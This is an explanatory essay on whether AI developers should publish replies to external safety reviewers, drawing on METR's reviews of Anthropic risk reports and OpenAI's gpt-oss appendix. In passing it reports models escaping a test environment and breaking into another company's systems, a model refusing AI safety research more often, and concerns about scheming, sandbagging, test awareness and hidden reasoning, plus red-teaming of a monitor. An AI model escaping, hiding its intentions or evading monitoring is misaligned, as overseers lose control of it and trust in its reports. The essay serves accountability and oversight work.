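# Should AI developers publish their replies to external safety reviewers?

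## What external reviewers do and what counts as a reply

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models, and they increasingly let outsiders check their claims. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the developer's tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. In a risk report, the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level, such as "very low". External reviewers are people or organisations outside the developer, paid or unpaid, who test the models or examine these claims. Many of them publish their findings, but the public learns much less often how the developer replied or what it changed as a result.

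A few organisations do much of this work. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own, and it has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. SecureBio tests what models can do in dangerous areas of biology. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

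### Four kinds of review

Most reviews test a model. The developer gives the reviewer access to a version of it, usually shortly before release and through an ordinary software interface, and the reviewer applies its own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside teams examined how well GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Some teams received versions with fewer safety measures. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can expose a model that underperforms on purpose. But a test of the finished model misses a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that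 much of the risk depends on how the company monitors and restricts its models.

Sometimes the reviewer examines the developer's methods instead of running tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its procedures and results with reviewers. They sent back structured recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure.

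When METR reviews a risk report, it asks of each claim whether the developer has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR agrees. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical one is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the most sceptical answer available on the key question was "<50% chance". METR based its own judgement of "very low" risk on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of trouble. A developer in this position can truthfully say that METR agreed with its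 conclusion without answering METR's criticism of its evidence.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, with nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI after models there had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Both exercises were small, and the second had real gaps because the reviewers could not query the model involved. The arrangement is now growing, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team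 had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### One review, stage by stage

The best-documented case is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

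An external review starts with the terms of access, which developers usually set in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The excerpts that OpenAI has released from its contracts require written approval before a reviewer publishes anything, and they treat the agreement's terms as confidential. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out its terms in an appendix. Both sides signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication altogether. METR could say publicly that the review was under way and tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

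Anthropic sent an unredacted draft of its risk report to a small METR team on 11 February 2026. The two sides talked in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document, and METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March. The next day METR submitted two reviews for clearance, one of the February text and one of the March text.

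Both METR and Anthropic raised possible errors throughout this correspondence. Anthropic had reported a change in how often the model refused to help with AI safety research, and METR complained that it had not analysed the cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the complaint. Anthropic also volunteered that there were methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can slip a suspicious side task into ordinary work unnoticed. It said the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about that score but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

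Both the public risk report and METR's review were redacted. Anthropic withheld five passages from the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR, which had read all five, thought disclosing them would have taught the public little about the risk, though part of one, in its view, could be released. In the review, METR reworded one minor point about how the model's training had changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was redacted much more heavily, with Anthropic removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

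METR published both reviews on 12 March and advised readers to use the first, because it covered the report METR originally received. By then Anthropic had already replied extensively in its messages and in the revised text. Any public reply from a developer would normally come when the reviews are published or later.

A developer can also fix the underlying problem, which is separate from improving the document. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% coverage to closer to 100%. Rewording the risk report would not achieve that. During the March embedded assessment, METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues.

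Follow-up is the least settled stage. METR expected the public risk report to end up similar to the 3 March version, and said it would publish another review if the public text changed in ways that mattered to its opinion (METR, 2026). It made no similar arrangement to check whether Anthropic had carried out the recommendations. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer who is not there continuously may not learn until the next review whether anyone acted on the last one.

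### Five things that people call a response

A developer that says it "responded to" a review could mean several things, some of which are much easier for readers to see than others.

The most common reply is probably a private factual correction. The developer reads a draft and points out mistakes, and the reviewer fixes them before publication. METR sent each of the several companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report* a draft one week ahead, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits after their comments. This practice is largely uncontroversial. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct errors, provided the companies gain no undue influence over the conclusions. But readers cannot tell whether the reviewer corrected an error or softened a criticism unless the reviewer describes what happened. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report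 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made small changes after feedback from Anthropic and altered none of their conclusions.

A silent revision is a change that a developer makes because of a review without saying so. Between the February and March versions of the sabotage report, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones because Anthropic had changed the text. One significant objection was that Anthropic's central argument traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, when other stages could produce it too. If METR had reviewed only the March text, readers would have seen a better argument with no sign that an outsider had asked for it. They can follow the change because METR published both reviews and listed the differences. Developers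 need no bad motive to revise silently, since most people edit documents this way, but readers then depend on the reviewer to keep a record of what changed.

In an itemised reply, the developer lists each recommendation and explains why it did or didn't adopt it. OpenAI did something like this for gpt-oss, recording which of the reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and explaining why it had rejected the rest. Readers can compare such a reply with the review if the reviewer's recommendations are also public.

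A rebuttal argues that the reviewer is wrong. Readers can see a published rebuttal, but a private one may persuade the reviewer to drop the dispute before they see the argument. METR marks some points in its reviews as "resolved by private correspondence", meaning that Anthropic gave it information or reasoning that persuaded it to withdraw an objection. Readers learn that METR changed its mind, but sometimes only roughly why. In the case of the refusals, METR reported that Anthropic had explained the cause but didn't say what it was. METR may well have been right to withdraw its objections, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

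Last, a developer can publish a progress report some months later on what it has done about the recommendations it accepted. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers first state what they intend to adopt and how, explain why they reject any key recommendation, and then report on their progress periodically. Readers of a progress report have only the developer's word that a fix exists, so someone with access still has to check.

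These distinctions affect any count of how often developers respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, counts a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. That standard excludes prompt but unannounced repairs and reasoned rebuttals, however good.

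### What accountability would require

People who want developers to publish replies usually say that doing so would make developers more accountable. Mark Bovens tried to define this vague term in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

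Openness alone does not meet Bovens's definition, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. An account that the actor is free to give or withhold, in whatever form it likes, does not meet the definition either, though Bovens accepts that an actor can place itself under an obligation, as with a voluntary audit. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise it is only providing information. These consequences may be informal, such as damaging publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Audit offices, for example, typically expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

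If METR is the forum, much of this relationship existed in the sabotage review without any published reply. Anthropic explained itself, and METR asked questions and passed judgement. The consequences were the weak part, because Anthropic had volunteered for the review and could have vetoed the publication of an unwelcome one. If the forum is instead the public, a legislature or a regulator, it can read METR's judgement, but it sees only the parts of Anthropic's argument that METR was free to pass on and chose to include.

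A published reply could fill that gap by supplying the explanation and justification, addressed to particular criticisms rather than to the public in general. It would also give others something to question, although questions are of little use if nobody has to answer them. A standing commitment to answer every recommendation would be closer to an obligation than a reply written when it suits the developer. A reply cannot provide a judge or a penalty. At most, it makes informal consequences more likely, because others can see when a developer misses the date it promised for a particular fix. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the same worry about embedded assessments, which may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

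The dispute is over whether publishing these replies would make developers more accountable for their safety claims or would mostly produce disclosure for show. Supporters argue that a public reply commits the developer to reasons and promises that others can check and hold it to. Sceptics expect developers to learn to write replies that look responsive without changing their conduct or giving readers more evidence. A third group would keep much of the exchange private, because replies can expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, and because both sides may speak more frankly when nobody else is reading.

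## What developers have published in reply so far

Developers have published few replies to their external reviewers, and readers can check some of these replies much more fully than others. For a Belfer Center study of November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from the reports and judged that 179 involved a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86.0%), they could find no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

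### What the 86% counts

The figure rests on two rounds of filtering. Casper and colleagues first kept only adverse empirical findings about identifiable models or developers. The hazard also had to look credible by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, the public documents in which companies set out the dangers they watch for. This left 211 findings. Using the companies' own standards makes it harder for them to object to the study's definition of danger. But it also excludes harms that the frameworks don't cover, so the 909 discarded findings are not necessarily reassuring. A second set of criteria, fixed in advance, reduced the 211 to the 179 significant findings.

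Only 25 findings, about 14%, had a response that met the researchers' strict definition. The company had to publicly credit a specific mitigation to the finding and respond in proportion to the risk. Deciding what is proportionate takes judgement, so companies may have answered some of the other 154 findings in ways the researchers considered too vague or too slight.

A developer may have acted on a finding even if there is no public record of it. For example, a tester might find a dangerous weakness before release, and the developer might retrain the model to remove it but describe only the finished version in the system card. That finding counts as unanswered. A finding also counts as unanswered if the developer acted on it but only the reviewer wrote about it. Some academics may never have sent their results to the company. The sample runs to August 2026, so companies had only a few months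 to answer the latest findings before the study came out.

The count could also make companies look too responsive, because a developer can announce a mitigation and credit the finding even if the mitigation doesn't work. The definition doesn't require anyone to test it. So the 86% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of hazards that developers left unaddressed. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify. That is already a problem for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a forum cannot judge a response it cannot see. The researchers found little record of government action either, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

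The definition also excludes replies that argue a point or improve a document without changing a model or its safeguards. The best-documented exchanges, between OpenAI and the reviewers of gpt-oss and between Anthropic and METR, consist mostly of such replies. Counting replies reveals little about these exchanges, so they need a closer reading.

### OpenAI's reply on gpt-oss

The fullest itemised reply from any developer is probably the one in an appendix to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous an attacker could make the model. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, unpublished details of the training data, and an hour to question the paper's authors.

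OpenAI had also narrowed what reviewers could recommend. METR reports that a recommendation had to concern additional tests or better ways of bringing out the model's dangerous capabilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. Under rules like these, a high adoption rate is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers have already left out anything that would take too long.

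The reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them as high urgency. The totals that OpenAI gives work out as follows.

| | Recommendations | Acted on | Not adopted | Refusals with a published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower urgency | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 22 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

OpenAI acted on three quarters of the urgent recommendations and a fifth of the rest, which seems a sensible priority for a few weeks of work. But it published nothing about the eight less urgent recommendations it turned down, not even what they were. METR writes that OpenAI gave it rationales for the recommendations it did not adopt, so OpenAI probably has reasons it hasn't published. The appendix has ten entries under recommendations implemented, one fewer than OpenAI counts, although a couple of entries seem to combine two requests.

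For some of the ten, OpenAI edited the paper, stating what it assumed about an attacker with few resources and specifying which experts' scores it used for comparison. Others took more work. OpenAI updated an out-of-date virology test and built a new biology test from questions that could not have been in the model's training data. Readers can check some of this because the card describes a new troubleshooting test and gives its results.

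The three published refusals are short, and they differ in quality.

A reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply "best-of-N" scaffolding to every test, which means letting the model make several attempts at a task and selecting the best. OpenAI answered that it had done part of this elsewhere and saw "limited expected additional gains from full reruns". Its list of adopted items includes trying a similar set-up on the hacking tests. This only partly answers the reviewer, because OpenAI gives no figure for the gain and no reason to think that a result from hacking would carry over to biology, where it found the model most capable. In its discussion of the hacking tests, OpenAI also warns that its results are probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding "could substantially increase observed performance". That warning is standard, but it is hard to reconcile with expecting little from more scaffolding.

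The reviewer also recommended dropping a test called ProtocolQA from the thresholds OpenAI uses to classify models. In this test, the model reads a common laboratory procedure containing an error and has to explain how to fix it. The reviewer thought the test covered the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation but kept the test, saying that it gave "a unique safety signal" and that removing it would have left "a major gap". This reply answers the objection directly and is the most persuasive of the three.

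It omits which conclusion the test supported, though. METR points out that o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the threshold for "High" capability, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. By keeping ProtocolQA, OpenAI kept what was then the main evidence that such models were below the threshold. To its credit, OpenAI also built the new troubleshooting test, and both o3 and gpt-oss fell short of the experts there as well, so the result was probably not specific to ProtocolQA. But OpenAI has not published how much weight it puts on each test, so readers can't tell how much depended on the decision to keep ProtocolQA.

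The last proposal OpenAI rejected concerned closed models, which people can use only through a developer's own service. These models decline some dangerous requests, so an open model might matter most where closed ones refuse. The reviewer proposed a calculation to estimate how far an open model could fill those gaps. OpenAI replied that closed models had hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks it uses for testing, with one exception, so the calculation "wouldn't give much signal" about real malicious tasks. This is a fair objection to the calculation, but it leaves the reviewer's concern unanswered, because tasks too harmless to provoke refusals cannot measure how much an open model would help where closed ones refuse.

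Readers can partly check OpenAI's reply against METR's account. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them high urgency, and judges that OpenAI implemented five of the six. OpenAI lists the sixth as implemented too, but METR graded it as partially addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High capability, and for a justification of those criteria. In the appendix, OpenAI reports that it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR found that OpenAI had published neither clear criteria nor reasons for them, and had instead told reviewers that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (set before the results came in) for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen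 them.

Anyone who read only OpenAI's appendix would have thought this item was settled. The disagreement probably also explains why the totals differ slightly. METR understood OpenAI to be claiming nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

A larger mismatch is harder to explain. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But OpenAI counts 12 high-urgency recommendations and METR made only six of those, which leaves six urgent recommendations among the other reviewers' five. Perhaps two reviewers made the same request and gave it different labels. OpenAI does not match its entries to reviewers, and METR describes only its urgent recommendations in detail, so readers cannot tell from the two accounts. Charnock and colleagues argue that detailed public reports help readers judge whether a developer's proposed action meets the concern,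 but here each side has published only a partial list.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post and asked for one substantive cut. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR says its conclusions did not change.

When the model card appeared, some readers complained that it didn't say whether the experts who had improved the tests believed those tests ruled out High capability. METR's account only partly answers this, because METR reviewed the method and did not assess the model overall. SecureBio did test the model, and OpenAI summarises its findings in the card. The version that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio had taken as the most capable open model at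 the time, and worse than o3. OpenAI added, citing its own internal comparisons, that newer open models had since become competitive with that version. This is a relevant reply to SecureBio's finding, but the card does not record whether SecureBio accepted it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has replied to METR mainly by revising its documents, and much of what outsiders know about those revisions comes from METR. Three rounds of review, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, show how far a reviewer can make up for a missing reply.

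The October round produced METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received a draft of the risk report on 20 August and the final version on 26 October, and both sides revised their documents in between. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review raises 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of its points but published only the final review, so readers don't know what most of the missing issues were, or whether Anthropic answered them with a better argument or with private evidence.

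METR describes one of these episodes fully. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look better. A model under that pressure could learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic attributed the error to internal miscommunication that had become clear only through METR's questions. METR has published the full list of assumptions, but Anthropic's answers remain private.

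Anthropic also replied to the review as a whole. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with METR's review and one by an internal team. They wrote that they largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time and discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements. They mentioned training changes meant to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor, and noted some further improvements in an appendix.

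Anthropic's statement that it agrees with most of the concerns and rejects some is candid, and few developers have said as much, but it is hard to use as a reply. One of METR's three remaining significant objections was that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Readers can't tell from the statement whether Anthropic accepts this objection. If it does, it should be less confident in its alignment tests, and if it doesn't, readers would want to know why.

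METR (2026) partly addressed this problem in March by reviewing both the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated both on the same scale, so readers can compare the ratings to see what the revision achieved.

METR's rating of one claim out of 15 changed between its review of the February text and its review of the March text. Anthropic had claimed that models trained under its current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR "mostly" agreed with the February version but found a "significant issue" in the reasoning behind it. METR agreed with the March version and rated the reasoning "sufficient". The ratings of the other 14 claims stayed the same. For example, METR remained "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

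Anthropic's revision removed several objections but did little to address METR's two main ones. METR thought that Anthropic relied too heavily on artificial test scenarios that the model might recognise, and had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

Only 20 days separated the two versions, which is long enough to fix an argument but probably too short to run a serious study of evaluation awareness, so the remaining objections don't necessarily reflect badly on Anthropic. Comparing the two reviews cannot show whether Anthropic rejected those objections, planned to deal with them later or had no answer, but a published reply could have made this clear in a few sentences.

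The comparison also shows that the reviewer changed its mind. In February METR wrote that the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were significant enough that the older model's good behaviour could not give strong assurance about the newer one. In March it wrote that the differences were "plausibly" significant enough, and it no longer asked Anthropic to support its view with experiments. The two passages do not explain why METR softened its position, and someone who read only the March review would not know that it had.

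In some places METR reported enough of a private reply for outsiders to follow the argument. For example, METR first raised a significant issue about missing information on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic then told METR more about an automated scan of those tasks, including that it had failed to run on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR reduced the issue to a minor one and said the 4% still left some uncertainty. This account is nearly as good as a published reply because it includes the unfavorable 4% figure as well as Anthropic's reassurance.

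Reviewing two versions requires little effort from the developer beyond permission, but it would have been impossible under the terms OpenAI applied to its gpt-oss drafts. The reviewer must also be able to read everything. Anthropic offered the unredacted sabotage report only to its own staff and some external reviewers, so the public could not have repeated METR's comparison.

METR used the method again in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The original review covers the report as it stood on 27 April. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, so this time the second review was based on a less finished text.

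The original review is the harshest of the three. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its own employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic's summary also counted one respondent's blank answer as a negative one. The mistake was small, affecting one of 16 responses (about 6%), but an outside reader could not have caught it from the summary. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, since AI that greatly speeds up AI research without taking it over could contribute to the same danger.

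METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning. The updated review repeats the doubts about surveys and the objection about acceleration, so the changes METR anticipated did not resolve either.

By May, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of evidence that was not in the report: its own tests and the model's record in public use since release. It said it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. This matters more than a dispute about survey design, because Anthropic will have to make the same sort of argument about stronger models before anyone has spent months using them. A reply could have said whether Anthropic still thought the survey was adequate, or what it would use instead next time.

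There is no clear sign that Anthropic published a point-by-point answer to the May review. The next place to look is its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at security specialists, describes the rating for automated research as still "low", but with "noticeably less conviction". It says this is because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic may have become more cautious because of METR, because its models had improved, or both. Readers can't determine which from a change in confidence six months later, or learn from it what became of the recommendations about the survey.

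The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review of the August report. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR discussed Anthropic's claims again in two publications in November 2026.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have published anything comparable to OpenAI's appendix, or even to Anthropic's general statement. A reply inside a long model card would be easy to miss, so they may have published one.

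Google and Meta have at least taken part in a review whose findings they could not block. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally. METR names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the four companies also gave METR access to nonpublic information. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR had for gpt-oss, but they protect the reviewer's side of the exchange, and the companies still sent their comments on the draft to METR privately.

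The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, includes a survey with six questions on external testing before release. Answers to such questions can describe a company's testing arrangements, but they don't explain what it did about a particular finding.

An earlier table, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), distinguishes between reviewers publishing independently, after the company has checked and possibly redacted the text, and the company providing its own summary of their findings. Such a summary can answer the reviewers well, but the company has then written both the criticism and the reply, and readers have no separate text to compare them against.

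## The case for publishing replies

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest proposal for changing this record. Their group includes Casper, who led the count of unanswered findings. Under their proposal, the reviewer in every embedded assessment would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, listing any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a report in response, with a timeline for the recommendations it adopts, and then provide progress updates.

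In one place they ask developers to explain why they reject "key recommendations", and in another to explain every rejection. OpenAI's gpt-oss reply would come close to meeting the first standard but fail the second, because OpenAI explained only why it rejected urgent recommendations.

A senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. The company could also state in its public reply who has to carry out each recommendation. Charnock and colleagues recognise that one employee may want to play down awkward findings, or may lack the authority to act on expensive ones. They therefore propose referring serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They expect referral to the government to be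 hard to arrange while reviews are voluntary.

They argue only that publishing these plans could increase accountability, and they do not test that claim. So the case depends on how a published reply would change what developers, reviewers and readers do. It might change their behavior in five ways.

### What a reply adds to a review

The simplest argument for publishing replies is that others can hold a developer to what it has said. Suppose Anthropic had answered METR's request for wider monitoring of Claude Code by promising to reach 90% coverage by September. In September METR could ask for the figure, and if Anthropic hadn't published it, anyone else could ask why. Without such a promise, METR can only repeat its recommendation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could recommend a deadline for each fix and later judge whether the developer had dealt with the problem. Judging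 this is easiest for reviewers who stay inside the company, because they can test whether a fix still works after the systems around it change.

Outsiders can hold a developer to the reasons it publishes, as well as to its promises. OpenAI declined a reviewer's request to run the biology tests on gpt-oss with several attempts per task, but the model is open to everyone, so another laboratory could run them that way. If the extra attempts raised the model's scores substantially, OpenAI would have to give a better reason for refusing or admit that the reviewer had been right.

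Replies would also show whether the developer disagrees with the reviewer or just hasn't made a fix yet, which readers couldn't tell from METR's two reviews of the sabotage report. The distinction matters because resolving a factual dispute may take an experiment or a third opinion, while a delay may only require a date for the fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. Readers of the gpt-oss exchange would then not have had to compare two documents to find the dispute over OpenAI's criteria for High capability.

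Reviewers also often work in conditions that make mistakes likely. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's engineers were probably better placed to notice some of the errors that could result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that qualified evaluators are few, that they often move in the same social circles as developers' staff, and that many of them think alike about the risks of AI, so they may all miss the same thing.

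Developers can correct most clear-cut factual errors while the review is still a draft. A public reply is more useful for errors noticed after publication, and for disputes over interpretation where the developer's argument hasn't persuaded the reviewer.

A duty to answer every finding would also force the company to decide whether to accept or decline each recommendation. Without that duty, a finding can stay with the team whose work the reviewer criticised, and that team has little reason to pass it upwards. METR's account of its three weeks of testing at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal to fix the weaknesses METR found, though Anthropic did act quickly on some of the serious ones.

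This argument supports an itemised list more than it supports publication. A developer that had to send the same list privately to METR or its own board would face the same decisions. Publication adds some pressure to finish the list and to give reasons outsiders will find respectable.

### When silence becomes a bad sign

If most developers replied to their reviewers, one that didn't would stand out. In 1981, two economists developed a strong version of this idea for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

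Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he labels a box "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number even when it is low.

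Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

The argument also works if readers are less suspicious than that. Suppose four developers have 0, 2, 5 and 9 unresolved serious findings. Readers know the four numbers but not which developer has which, and a truthful reply would reveal a developer's number. Readers assume that a silent developer has the average number of findings among the silent developers. Each developer wants readers to think its number is as low as possible.

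If nobody replies, readers assume that each developer has (0 + 2 + 5 + 9) / 4 = 4 unresolved findings. The developer with 0 can do better by replying, so it does. The average for the other three rises to 16 / 3, or about 5.3, which gives the developer with 2 even more reason to reply. Once it does, the average for the remaining two is 7. The developer with 5 was content while readers assumed 4, but now it replies too. Only the developer with 9 is still silent, and it gains nothing from its silence because readers can work out its number.

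Now suppose that replying has drawbacks, such as legal risk, staff time or the chance of helping an attacker, and that developers mind these as much as 3 extra findings. A developer will then reply only if its own number of findings plus 3 is lower than the number readers assume for silent developers.

| Developers still silent | Readers assume | If replying is free | If replying costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
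| 0, 2, 5 and 9 | 4 | 0 replies | 0 replies, because 0 + 3 = 3 is below 4 |
| 2, 5 and 9 | about 5.3 | 2 replies | 2 replies, because 2 + 3 = 5 is below 5.3 |
| 5 and 9 | 7 | 5 replies | Both stay silent, because 5 + 3 = 8 and 9 + 3 = 12 are above 7 |
| 9 | 9 | Silence hides nothing | Not reached |

When replying has a cost, only some developers reply. Readers assume the developer with 5 has 7, but replying would hurt it more than that mistake does. The developer with 9 benefits from staying silent, since readers assume it has only 7 too. The developer with 5 would reply if the cost fell below 2, perhaps through an agreed standard format that takes less work and less legal review.

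More suspicious readers could also get that reply. If they assumed the worst of every silent developer, as Grossman's buyers do, silence would count as 9, and the developer with 5 would reply because that would leave it at 8. The readers would then be right to assume the worst, because only the developer with 9 would still be silent. But that developer wouldn't reply however suspicious readers were, because replying would leave it at 12 and they can't assume anything worse than 9.

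### What the argument assumes

The Belfer Center study found no adequate public response to 86% of significant findings, so some of these models' assumptions probably don't hold. Grossman asked what a law requiring sellers to disclose would add to a law against lying. In his model, where disclosure costs nothing and anyone can check it, the seller discloses everything without being told to. If AI developers behaved that way, nobody would need to campaign for published replies.

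The case for publishing replies depends partly on whether outsiders can verify them. Grossman limits his argument to statements that are easy to check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can define "best" precisely. A reviewer who can see the logs can check the statement "We monitor 95% of coding sessions", but "We have strengthened our monitoring" is closer to the doctor's claim because it doesn't specify what "strengthened" means.

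Many important replies may be more like the doctor's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful system might try to undermine human control. Brundage and colleagues also point out that some evidence is confidential for good reasons and takes an expert to interpret. The public would therefore often need a reviewer to check it.

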